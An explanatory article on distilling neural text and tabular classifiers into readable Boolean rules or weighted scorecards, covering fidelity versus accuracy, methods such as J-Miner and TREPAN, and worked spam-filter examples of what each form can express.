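# Distilling a neural classifier into Boolean rules or a weighted scorecard

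## What it means to distil a classifier into rules or a scorecard

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for emails, and toxic or acceptable for comments. Many of the best classifiers are neural networks, which compute an answer by combining the input with a very large number of weights through multiplication and addition. Training adjusts these weights until the answers fit a set of labelled examples. The network outputs a class label, perhaps with a confidence, but gives no reasons for it. Inspecting the network rarely reveals the reasons, because a single weight seldom corresponds to anything people have a word for.

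Distilling such a network means building a small stand-in that a person can read. The recipe is short: run the trained network over a collection of inputs, record the label it gives each one, and fit a simple model to those labels. Researchers call the simple model a surrogate. It learns from the network's answers, mistakes included, where an ordinary model would learn from the true ones. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as a minimisation. With f for the network and g for a candidate surrogate, the aim is to find the g with the smallest value of

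L(g, f) + λ · R(g)

where L measures how far g departs from the network, R measures how large or complicated g is, and λ sets how much disagreement one will accept in exchange for a smaller model. Engineers also use the word distillation for training a small network to copy a big one, which saves computing time but need not leave anything a person can read. A readable surrogate usually takes one of two forms. Boolean rules combine yes-or-no facts with AND, OR and NOT. A scorecard gives each fact some points, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold.

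### Fidelity and accuracy

Because the surrogate learns from one set of labels and the world supplies another, there are two ways to mark its work. On a test set of n inputs, with y for the true label of input x:

fidelity of g = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / n

accuracy of g = (number of inputs where g(x) = y) / n

Suppose a network labels 100 emails and gets 60 of them right.

- A surrogate that repeats the network's label every time has 100% fidelity and 60% accuracy.
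- A surrogate that gives the true label every time has 100% accuracy and 60% fidelity.

A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy are often close in practice, which makes them easy to confuse. When the surrogate and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If a network is 90% accurate and a surrogate has 95% fidelity to it, the surrogate's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%.

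*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for surrogates of small language models, each fine-tuned (trained further) on one classification task. On spam text messages, the network was 98.0% accurate, and a short Boolean rule agreed with the network on 98.0% of messages and with the true labels on 96.7%. On HateXplain, a hate-speech task with more than two classes, the network was only 62.2% accurate, and the short rules agreed with it on 67.3% of inputs and with the true labels on 51.2%. Reading the 67.3% as accuracy would overstate how well the rules detect hate speech by about 16 percentage points.

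### One spam filter, written four ways

A surrogate reads variables, which are yes-or-no facts about an input. Take three of them for an email: it contains a link, it mentions money, it comes from a known sender. Suppose that a network's decisions come down to flagging an email exactly when

link AND money AND NOT known sender.

This is a Boolean formula with three literals, a literal being one variable or its negation. Logicians sort such formulas by their layout. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, and conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of ORs. The spam formula happens to be both at once, since it consists of a single AND group with nothing to OR it with, or equally of three one-literal conditions joined by AND. The difference shows up in a stricter filter, one that flags strangers' emails for either a link or a mention of money:

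- DNF: (link AND NOT known sender) OR (money AND NOT known sender)
- CNF: (link OR money) AND NOT known sender

The DNF version flags an email if it matches any rule in a list, while the CNF version flags it only if it meets every condition in a list.

A rule list puts if-then rules in order, and the first rule that applies decides. The original filter becomes:

1. IF known sender THEN deliver
2. ELSE IF link AND money THEN flag
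3. ELSE deliver

The order of the rules matters because swapping the first two would make the filter flag an email from a known sender that contained a link and mentioned money.

The scorecard for the same filter gives a link +2 points, money +2 and a known sender −3, and flags an email whose total is 3 or more. Three yes-or-no variables allow eight kinds of email, few enough to check them all:

| Link | Money | Known sender | Formula | Scorecard total | Scorecard |
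|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | deliver | 0 | deliver |
| no | no | yes | deliver | −3 | deliver |
| no | yes | no | deliver | 2 | deliver |
| no | yes | yes | deliver | 2 − 3 = −1 | deliver |
| yes | no | no | deliver | 2 | deliver |
| yes | no | yes | deliver | 2 − 3 = −1 | deliver |
| yes | yes | no | flag | 2 + 2 = 4 | flag |
| yes | yes | yes | deliver | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | deliver |

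The two surrogates give the same verdict in every row, so they classify every email identically and are equally faithful to any network. Here they differ only in how they state the decision.

The formula shows only whether its conditions hold, while the scorecard also gives a margin, the distance between the total and the threshold. The stranger's email with a link and money exceeds the threshold by one point, while the same email from a known sender falls two points short. These margins should be read with caution, because weights of +1, +1 and −1 with a threshold of 2 would produce the same eight verdicts with different margins. The scorecard is also easier to make stricter, since lowering its threshold from 3 to 2 turns it into the stricter filter, whereas the formula needs rewriting.

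Weighted sums and rules can coincide inside networks too. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a network with a single output unit and five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5. The inputs carry weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. That unit is already a scorecard. Craven shows that three AND rules describe it exactly:

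- x1 AND x2 AND x3
- x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5
- x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5

The middle rule holds because x1 and x2 contribute 6 + 4 = 10, which is above 9, and when x5 is absent, no values of x3 and x4 can bring the sum back down. Removing any literal from the rule breaks this guarantee.

### A model of every decision or an account of one

The surrogates above cover every input that the network might receive. Much of the research on explaining networks tries to explain only a single decision. The code examples in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, show both approaches. For a global surrogate, the user trains a network, collects its predicted labels on the data, and fits a decision tree at most three questions deep to those labels. For a local surrogate, the user picks one input, generates random neighbours of it, and fits a model only to that neighbourhood. The resulting explanation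 is valid only for that input.

Some explanations of a single decision use no surrogate. Vidal and Ferry define a counterfactual as a smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. For the email in the last row of the table, the counterfactual is a change of sender. That is useful to the person whose email it is, but it doesn't show how an email with a link and no mention of money would be classified. The whole formula gives a prediction for that case and the other seven.

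In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) build a global model from many local explanations. They sum the effects that an explanation method attributes to each feature, with no further fitting of their sizes, and measure how well the total reproduces the network on unseen data. They use this constructed surrogate to evaluate the explanation method, and distinguish it from a surrogate fitted to match the network as closely as its form allows. A fitted surrogate is the relevant kind for measuring how well a short rule or a scorecard can match a network.

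### Whether to distil at all

A person who wants a readable model could skip the network and train the rules or scorecard directly on the true labels. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for doing this when decisions affect people's health or liberty. She writes that "explanations must be wrong", because if one matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a network 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and a person facing a particular decision can't tell whether the explanation is right in their case. Adding an explanation also means troubleshooting two models instead of one.

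Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm trained directly on records from Broward County, Florida, produced a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. She argues that for structured data with meaningful columns, complicated models often don't perform significantly better than simple ones.

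Rudin also uses COMPAS to warn about surrogates. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs while using different inputs. She prefers to call such surrogates summaries of predictions.

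Part of this argument is too strong, because perfect fidelity is possible. Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with yes-or-no inputs and discrete classes, because there are only finitely many inputs to cover. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that compiles a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, into one tree with identical output on every input. But nobody can promise that a perfectly faithful surrogate will be small enough for a person to read, and Rudin's 10% problem still applies to small surrogates.

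Rudin's advice is for someone who can choose which model to deploy. An auditor, who might be a regulator, a customer or a new engineering team, may have to examine a network that is already sorting people's messages, and training a better filter would not reveal what that network does. The auditor most wants to understand the emails the network gets wrong, but training on true labels pushes a new model to classify those emails correctly. Gao and colleagues extract explicit rules for this purpose, so that practitioners can look for spurious cues and failure modes before a classifier goes into use. Vidal and Ferry agree with Rudin where a readable model performs well enough, but they see many situations in which a more complex model predicts better and needs explaining afterwards.

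*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) presents further evidence for the critics' case before answering it, citing an experiment in which explanation methods gave reassuring accounts of untrained models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that the remedy is systematic validation, much as the sciences have learned to manage the biases of human experts. Surrogates are well suited to validation because anyone who can run the network can measure their fidelity to it on new inputs. But measuring fidelity doesn't establish that the network is free of discrimination. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves for a simple setting that a surrogate tree can fail to reveal a network's discriminatory decisions.

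In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, scorecards matched the network about equally well whether their weights were fitted to the network's labels or to the true ones. The original scorecards used 16 variables, chosen with the help of the network's predictions, and reproduced 88.8% of its decisions on average across six two-class tasks. Keeping the variables but refitting the weights to the true labels lowered this fidelity only to 88.7%. On the 281 test inputs that the network got wrong, the original scorecards repeated 66.2% of its mistakes and the refitted ones 63.7%, a difference of seven inputs.

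Learning from the true labels did nearly as well, but this is weaker evidence against the auditor's case than it first appears, because the variables in both versions came from the network's internal activations. Scorecards that learned from the network's own labels but used words from the text as variables repeated only 50.9% of its mistakes. The surrogates' resemblance to their networks therefore seems to have come mostly from the variables. Gao and colleagues' refit still relied on the network for its variables, so it can't show how closely one of Rudin's directly trained models would have matched the same errors.

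### Where the two forms came from

Rule extraction from neural networks dates from the late 1980s, when Saito and Nakano searched for combinations of inputs that reliably produced a given output. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik turned expert-written rules into a network, trained it on problems from molecular biology, and extracted the corrected rules. Their fuller account, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), contains both of the forms compared above. The method groups connections of similar weight, writes each unit as a list of weighted conditions with a threshold, and then, where it can, simplifies that list into a rule such as "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}". Craven, Shavlik's student, defined the general task as producing a description of a trained network that people can understand, and explicitly required fidelity,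 meaning that the description closely approximates the network's behaviour. His TREPAN algorithm built decision trees from the network's outputs for queried inputs, without using its weights.

Scorecards are older than neural networks. Rudin traces them back at least to 1928, when the criminologist Burgess gave prisoners points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" to predict who would violate parole. Physicians have since developed hundreds of point scores, such as APACHE III (1991), which estimates the risk of death in intensive care. Lenders use the same additive form for credit. People could calculate these scores with little or no computing help, which did much to spread them. These scorecards predict outcomes such as deaths, defaults and parole violations, while one distilled from a neural network uses the same form to predict the network's output.

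## Choosing the yes-or-no variables and querying the network

Fitting Boolean rules or a scorecard first requires choosing which yes-or-no variables to use and which inputs to label with the network. Both forms can only combine the variables they are given, so the choice of variables limits the fidelity of both.

Suppose the spam filter's variables no longer include whether the sender is known. Of 100 emails that contain a link and mention money, the network flags the 70 from strangers and delivers the 30 from known senders. All 100 now have the same variable values, so a surrogate must classify them all the same way. The best it can do is flag them all and disagree with the network on 30, and neither better weights nor a longer formula can reduce that number.

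In general, K variables allow 2^K patterns of values. For a network with two classes, the highest fidelity that any surrogate can reach on n inputs is

ceiling = (sum, over all patterns, of the larger of the two class counts) / n

where the class counts are the numbers of inputs with that pattern that the network puts in each class. Adding a variable can never lower this ceiling on a fixed set of inputs. But 16 variables allow 65,536 patterns, and in a data set of a few thousand inputs many patterns will occur only once. Each of those counts as a perfect match, so the ceiling is too optimistic about new inputs.

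### Inputs, words, neurons and learned features

When the inputs are tables of measurements, the variables are usually comparisons with a threshold, such as "age over 60". *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) distils small medical classifiers into rules whose conditions can also compare one feature with another, multiply a feature by a constant or raise it to a power. Such conditions can raise the limit on how closely the rules match the classifier, but few readers could interpret a condition like "0.8 times blood pressure exceeds age squared".

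For text, the simplest variable is whether a particular word appears. Anyone can check this by reading the message, without access to the network. The weakness is that a network may respond to the meaning of a whole phrase, which can be expressed in many different words.

The alternative is to take variables from inside the network. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, do this with single neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, for every input. They turn a neuron into a yes-or-no variable by asking whether its activation reaches a threshold t. To choose t for a class c, they search for the value with the highest purity:

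purity(t) = (share of class-c inputs with activation at least t) + (share of other inputs with activation below t)

A neuron that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and one unrelated to the class has a purity of about 1. For each class, the method keeps the neurons with the highest purity.

A thresholded neuron has no readable label, so Geng and colleagues add a step to describe what turns it on. With tabular data, they fit a small formula or decision tree that predicts from the input when the neuron is on. With text, they start from a list of keywords and word patterns, mask each one in turn, and link the neuron to any whose removal switches it off. On four small benchmarks, their rules matched the network on 90.3% to 92.7% of inputs. Describing neurons this way introduces its own errors because the small formula only approximates the neuron. A person also supplies the keyword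 list, so the explanation can't include a cue missing from that list.

Single neurons have a deeper problem, which Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, describe in reviewing earlier work: one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express the first one's activations. It works in two steps:

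z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and z is a longer list in which only a few entries are non-zero for any input. The function σ keeps z sparse, for example by keeping only the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. The second step reconstructs h from z as ĥ, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is called a feature, and ideally each feature corresponds to a single idea.

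Le Bail and colleagues adapt this to classifiers by training a small classifier alongside the autoencoder to reproduce the network's own labels from a reserved group of features. This pushes the features that matter for the task into that group. They also limit how often any feature may activate, because some were active on a very large share of the data and closely correlated with one another. To check that the features retain enough information, they replace h with ĥ, run the rest of the network, and count how often the label stays the same. That check uses every feature at its full numerical value, and sixteen features reduced to yes or no could retain much less information.

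Autoencoder features have no names either. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for interpreting them. It shows snippets of text that activate a feature, lets the user type in new text to see whether the feature activates, and plots the feature's strength against the network's predicted probability for each class.

### How J-Miner finds its variables

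J-Miner, the method of Gao and colleagues, gets names from the network's vocabulary. Its networks are language models, mostly Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 0.8 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each of nine tasks. Six of the tasks have two classes and cover spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, sentiment in IMDB film reviews, toxicity in online comments, and sarcasm in headlines. The other three are HateXplain and two versions of SNIPS, which sorts requests to a voice assistant into three or seven kinds. On the two-class tasks, the prompt contains the task, the text and an instruction to answer with a single label, 1 or 0. Accuracy on these six tasks ranged from 50.0% to 76.2% before fine-tuning and from 85.5% to 98.0% after it.

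A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. After the last layer it converts the hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, which is how it normally predicts the next word. J-Miner performs this conversion early, on hidden states from intermediate layers. Those states aren't yet in the form that the final step requires, so J-Miner first multiplies them by a matrix J, which estimates how changes at that layer carry through to the last one. The researchers calculate J by averaging over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The scores for layer ℓ and position p are

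r(ℓ, p) = U · Norm(J_ℓ · h(ℓ, p))

where h is the hidden state, Norm is the network's final rescaling step and U is the matrix that produces vocabulary scores. This technique is called the Jacobian lens.

From these scores J-Miner builds its variables as follows:

1. At each position in the message, and at each layer from the 15th to the last of 24, it keeps the three highest-scoring words. It ignores the positions occupied by the instructions and by the final request for a decision.
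2. It converts the words to lower case and drops one-character fragments. It also drops words that name the task or its classes, such as "spam" and "toxic", along with common template words such as "yes" and "positive". If these stayed in, a variable could simply repeat the verdict.
3. It merges all occurrences of a word within a message. The variable "cash" is on if "cash" reached the top three anywhere in the message, at any of those layers.
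4. It discards words that are on for fewer than 3% of the inputs used to build the surrogate. This leaves between 521 and 6,550 candidates per task.
5. It ranks the remaining words by the gap between two firing rates, the share of inputs on which a word is on among those the network puts in class 1 and the same share for class 0. The top 16 become the surrogate's variables.

The gap has an exact meaning. Suppose "cash" is on for 70% of the messages that the network labels as spam and 10% of those it labels as acceptable. A surrogate with only this variable has four possible rules. It can flag everything, flag nothing, flag when "cash" is on, or flag when "cash" is off. Balanced fidelity is the average of the surrogate's fidelity on the two classes, so the first two rules score 0.50 each. Flagging when "cash" is on agrees with the network on 70% of the spam and 90% of the rest, for a balanced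 fidelity of (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. Flagging when it is off scores 0.20. Gao and colleagues prove that the best of the four always scores

1/2 + gap/2

which here is 0.50 + 0.60/2 = 0.80. The purity that Geng and colleagues use for neurons is almost the same measure. It equals 1 plus the difference in firing rates, so half the purity is the balanced fidelity of the rule that predicts the class whenever the neuron is on.

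Balanced fidelity can differ from ordinary fidelity when one class is rare. If the network labelled only 10% of messages as spam, the "cash" rule would match it on 88% of messages (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 90%), while a rule that never flagged anything would match it on 90%. The difference matters little in J-Miner's two-class tests, which contain equal numbers of each true class.

A more serious limitation is that the ranking scores each word alone. If two words are on for exactly the same messages, both may rank highly although the second adds nothing. Finding the smallest set of variables that reaches a given fidelity is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Gao and colleagues show this by converting the problem of covering a set of items with as few groups as possible into a choice of variables. In practice, the ranking came close to an exhaustive search when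 choosing two variables. Scorecards using the top-ranked words averaged 81.1% fidelity on new inputs, against 82.1% for the best pairs. With 16 variables there are too many combinations to try, but the ranked words beat the median of 100 random orderings by 20.6 percentage points.

This method ranks rare cues low. A word that appears in 4% of spam and nowhere else has a gap of only 0.04, even though it determines the verdict whenever it appears. Le Bail and colleagues warn that averaging over a whole data set undervalues such features, and they also measure a feature's influence on only the inputs that activate it. An auditor looking for an unusual trigger would want the second measurement, because J-Miner's top 16 will probably omit the trigger.

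### Internal variables against literal words

To test whether looking inside the network helps, Gao and colleagues built a second set of scorecards from words that appear in the text. Both sets had 16 variables, used the same ranking and 3% filter, and were trained on the same network labels. The table gives their fidelity on new inputs. Its last column gives the share of internal activations in which the variable's printed name also appears in the message.

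| Task | Internal variables | Literal words | Activations with the name in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 92.3% | 5.8% |
| Tweet sentiment | 84.3% | 62.3% | 4.1% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 78.7% | 27.0% |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 69.8% | 6.6% |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 61.0% | 1.5% |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 66.3% | 13.5% |
| Mean | 88.8% | 71.7% | 9.8% |

Internal variables perform best on every task. Their margin is smallest for spam, which a few words such as "click" can identify, and largest for toxicity, which people can express without any particular word. When the researchers repeated four of the tasks with six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families, internal variables performed best in all 24 combinations, by 11.5 to 35.5 points.

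Sixteen is a tight limit for literal words, since most words are missing from most messages. Doubling the limit to 32 helps only a little. On the five tasks with enough common words to test this, 32 literal words reached 74.6%, while a single internal variable reached 80.4%. A variable that stood for a phrase or a group of synonyms, rather than a single word, would cover more messages and might close some of the gap.

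The internal variables may do well partly because the hidden states J-Miner reads already contain a partial judgement. The prompt names the task before the message begins, so such a judgement could form over the message itself, and some of the 88.8% may come from reading it off. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the network hasn't already settled on its answer by then. At the 15th layer, reading the label directly from the position where the network will give its answer matched the final decision on only 54.7% to 60.3% of inputs in tweet sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. Scorecards built from the message positions at the same layer matched it on 83.0% to 89.0%.

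Using the hidden states mattered much more than how they were read. Average fidelity across four tasks was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with a simpler version that omits the matrix J, 91.7% with sparse autoencoder features, and 68.0% with literal words. The autoencoder features had the highest fidelity on three of the tasks, but the lowest of the hidden-state methods on tweet sentiment, at 81.7%.

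The Jacobian lens does give its variables more readable names. Of the 64 variables it selected across the four tasks, 63 had complete English words as names. Without J, only 24 did, and the other names included Arabic and Chinese characters and fragments such as "erci" and "pekt". The autoencoder's features had no labels. Choosing the Jacobian lens therefore means losing one or two points of fidelity to get words that a person can at least read.

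### What a variable's name means

Those words may not accurately describe what the variables detect. On average, only 9.8% of activations occurred in messages that contained the variable's name. Even this figure is generous, because the researchers also counted names that appeared inside longer words, such as "bad" in "badge".

They also refitted the scorecards with each kind of activation on its own. Scorecards that used only the activations without a literal match had a mean fidelity of 88.6%, almost exactly the original score. Scorecards that used only the literal matches had a mean fidelity of 63.3%, lower than the scorecards built from ordinary words. Nearly all of the surrogate's fidelity therefore comes from activations that its printed names don't literally describe.

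Many of these events may still make sense. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was on at the words "dark" and "shameless", which is reasonable. One of the stranger cases is the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", where the variable "amazing" was on at "soooo". The network and the scorecard both classified the tweet as negative, the scorecard because the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed "amazing". A person who read "amazing" as praise would misunderstand what the network had detected, which could be just emphasis.

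Negation is even easier to misread. In a Boolean formula, NOT amazing means that "amazing" never reached the top three at any position or layer that J-Miner checked, not that the writer was disappointed. A neutral message about bus times would probably satisfy NOT amazing, and it could also satisfy NOT bad. In the earlier spam filter, NOT known sender has its everyday meaning because the variable records a fact about the email.

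To test whether the variables point to words that matter, Gao and colleagues took the active variable with the largest effect on each scorecard and deleted the words where it was on. If the variable counted towards toxicity, for example, deleting those words should have made the network's score less toxic. The score moved in the expected direction in 51% to 74% of cases, depending on the task. Deleting the same number of random words did so 12.5 percentage points less often on average. In the toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" reversed the verdict.

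This support for the variables is moderate and incomplete. Deleting words often changes several variables at once, and some variables are on at punctuation marks. When the researchers left out every position without a letter or digit, fidelity on toxicity fell from 90.5% to 84.7%. To know what the variable "amazing" means in a given surrogate, a reader needs to see a sample of messages where it was on, similar to the samples that Kerrigan and colleagues' tool provides for autoencoder features.

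### Where the labelled inputs come from

Because the network supplies the labels, the surrogate can learn from inputs whose true class is unknown. Craven gives the example of molecular biologists, who have many DNA sequences that no one has yet characterised.

The safest queries are real inputs of the kind the network will receive in use. For the two-class tasks, Gao and colleagues used each network's training and validation examples together, 2,400 texts in most cases, and kept separate texts for testing. An auditor who reuses training examples gives the surrogate fewer of the network's mistakes to learn from, because networks usually make fewer mistakes on examples they were trained on.

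A decision tree divides its data at every question, so only a handful of real examples may reach the lower branches. Craven's TREPAN solves this by generating inputs and labeling them with the network until each branch has a minimum number of examples, which the user sets. It draws a value for each feature according to how often that value occurs in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the branch. Because it draws the features separately, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 12-year-old with a pension.

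In 1996 Craven compared this approach with two alternatives on six tasks. When TREPAN drew inputs evenly from the whole range of possible values, fidelity was considerably lower on three tasks, including one based on telephone data, where the tree's questions concerned regions that contained almost no real cases. When TREPAN used only the training examples, fidelity also fell on three tasks and changed little on two, but on the telephone task it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Features in that task depended heavily on one another, and Craven concluded that the generated inputs had lowered the tree's fidelity. So extra queries helped when they resembled real inputs but could otherwise make the tree less faithful to the network.

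Sometimes the training data are unavailable because of privacy rules or because the network's owner won't share them. Kodavanti and colleagues tested this situation on three medical data sets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, they generated as many random inputs as the original data set contained, keeping each feature between its original minimum and maximum. They labelled these inputs with the network, evolved a rule set to match the labels, and compared the results with rules evolved from the network's labels on real patients.

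Their scores measure accuracy on true labels, so they show the effect on fidelity only indirectly. On patients similar to those in the network's training data, rules from random inputs were less accurate than rules from real inputs in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. In one of the breast cancer comparisons, the network was 100% accurate, so the rules' accuracy was also their fidelity, which was 94.7% with real inputs and 92.7% with random ones. In another, the network was 92.5% accurate and the rules from random inputs were 82.4% accurate, so the two must have disagreed on at least 10.1% of patients.

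Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network behaves erratically in regions where it had little training data, and that rules fitted to random inputs copy this behaviour and cover ordinary cases less well. That makes a small rule set less useful for checking decisions about typical patients, but someone worried about unusual or deliberately contrived inputs might want those regions covered. Craven accepts that sampling inputs evenly is reasonable when the aim is equal fidelity everywhere. However, he expects that in many domains no concise tree or rule set can achieve this, so TREPAN concentrates on the inputs most likely to occur.

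Random generation is harder to justify for text, because words drawn independently rarely form anything a person would write. An auditor without the original messages would do better to collect real ones from a similar source and label them with the network.

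## What each form can state briefly

A surrogate with 16 binary variables may have to reproduce a table of 65,536 outputs to reach its fidelity ceiling. Some of these tables can be written as a short Boolean formula, and others as a short list of weights. The first spam filter above can be written either way, but many tables that take one line in one form are enormous in the other, or impossible to express.

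A DNF can express any truth table. It joins the variable values in each row marked "flag" with AND, then joins the rows with OR. Merging rows often shortens the result, but sometimes no rows can be merged. One example is a network that flags an input whenever an odd number of its variables are on. Changing any one variable reverses the verdict, as Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel point out in *Interpretable DNFs* (2025), so every AND group must include every variable. With 16 variables, the DNF needs 32,768 groups of 16 literals each.

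A scorecard never grows like this, because it has one weight per variable and a threshold. What it lacks is range. It can express only linear threshold functions, which Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, define as

f(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where each x is 1 or 0, each w is a weight and τ is the threshold.

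A scorecard can express 14 of the 16 possible truth tables for two variables. The exceptions are "exactly one of A and B" and its opposite, "both or neither". Suppose a network flags an email when its language doesn't suit the recipient, and the variables are "the email is in French" and "the recipient reads French". A French email should lose points if the recipient reads French and gain points otherwise. A scorecard can't do this because it gives "the email is in French" the same weight for every recipient.

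The share of truth tables that a scorecard can express falls quickly as variables are added. The counts below come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*.

| Variables | Possible functions | Functions a scorecard can express | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
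| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

These shares make scorecards look weaker than they are, because short formulas also cover only a tiny share of the functions. In J-Miner, Gao and colleagues allow a formula up to five literals, drawn from the same 16 variables that the scorecard weights. This limit allows fewer than 8 billion formulas, counting 32 choices for each literal, 14 ways to bracket five of them, and AND or OR at each of the four joins. Scorecards can express over 144 quadrillion functions of just nine variables. If a 16-variable scorecard matches a network better than a five-literal formula does, the reason may be that scorecards can express more functions, so the result alone doesn't show that the network adds up evidence.

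### Three out of five

Suppose five cues count equally against an email, and the network flags it when at least three are present. The scorecard gives each cue one point and sets the threshold at 3.

The DNF is much longer. Some AND group has to flag an email with only the cues x1, x2 and x3. That group must include all three cues, because if it left out x1, for example, it would also flag an email with only x2 and x3, which the network delivers. It can't include a fourth cue, because the first email has only three. Each of the ten ways to choose three cues from five needs its own group, so the DNF has 10 groups and 30 literals.

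CNF is no shorter. It requires at least one cue to be present in every set of three, which again takes ten groups of three. In *BoolXAI*, Kadıoğlu, Zhu and colleagues use the same example and count 29 literals for a CNF, but six of its 11 variables are auxiliary, standing for intermediate results rather than facts about the input. They also trained a decision tree on the example, and it contained 19 questions. A tree that checks the cues in turn and stops as soon as the verdict is certain also has 19.

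Nesting helps more than either normal form. This formula is exact and has 15 literals:

(x1 AND x2 AND (x3 OR x4 OR x5)) OR ((x1 OR x2) AND ((x3 AND x4) OR (x5 AND (x3 OR x4)))) OR (x3 AND x4 AND x5)

It is half the length of the DNF, though few readers would recognise it as "three out of five".

With a limit of five literals, a formula can only approximate the decision. One candidate is

(x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x4 OR x5))

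Five variables allow 32 inputs, which the next table groups by the number of cues present.

| Cues present | Inputs | Correct verdict | Inputs the formula flags | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | deliver | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | deliver | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | deliver | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | flag | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | flag | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | flag | 1 | 0 |

The formula wrongly flags emails whose only cues are x1 and x2, x3 and x4, or x3 and x5. It wrongly delivers those whose only cues are x1, x4 and x5 or x2, x4 and x5. It agrees on the other 27 of 32 inputs, or 84%. All five errors are close to the threshold, and the formula agrees on only 15 of the 20 inputs with two or three cues. If most real emails had two or three cues, its fidelity would be closer to 75%.

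The gap widens rapidly with more variables. "At least 8 of 16" is a scorecard with sixteen weights of 1, but its smallest DNF has 12,870 groups of eight literals and its smallest CNF has 11,440 groups of nine. Each has 102,960 literals in total.

### When one fact changes which others matter

Now suppose the network is strict about links from strangers but lets people the recipient knows send them freely. From a known sender, it flags only an attached program. Write A for a known sender, B for an attached program and C for a link. The decision is "if A then B, otherwise C", or

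(A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C)

This has four literals and uses A twice. No scorecard can match it. To see why, compare two pairs of emails:

- The network flags an email with only C, and an email with A and B.
- The network delivers an email with only B, and an email with A and C.

Each pair contains A, B and C exactly once, so the two pairs have the same combined total under any weights. But both emails in the first pair must reach the threshold and both in the second must fall short of it, which would make the first pair's combined total higher.

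Since no scorecard gets all eight inputs right, the best possible score is seven. The scorecard 2B + A + C, with a threshold of 3, achieves it:

| A: known sender | B: program | C: link | Formula | 2B + A + C | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | deliver | 0 | deliver |
| no | no | yes | flag | 1 | **deliver** |
| no | yes | no | deliver | 2 | deliver |
| no | yes | yes | flag | 3 | flag |
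| yes | no | no | deliver | 1 | deliver |
| yes | no | yes | deliver | 2 | deliver |
| yes | yes | no | flag | 3 | flag |
| yes | yes | yes | flag | 4 | flag |

The one error is an email from a stranger with a link and no program, which could easily be the most common kind of spam in the mailbox. Any scorecard must get at least one of the four kinds of email in the two pairs wrong, but suitable weights can make any one of them the only mistake. The best scorecard therefore gets only the rarest of the four wrong, and its fidelity on this decision is 100% minus that kind's share of the mail. If that share is 1%, the fidelity is 99%.

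The weights are less trustworthy than the fidelity. In the scorecard above, a known sender adds a point towards flagging. The scorecard 2C + B − A, with a threshold of 2, also gets seven of the eight cases right, but in it a known sender subtracts a point. Readers who saw only one scorecard would reach opposite conclusions about how the network treats known senders, depending on which one they saw. In the network itself, a known sender counts against an email with a program and no link, but in favour of one with a link and no program.

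### Nesting, exceptions and repeated parts

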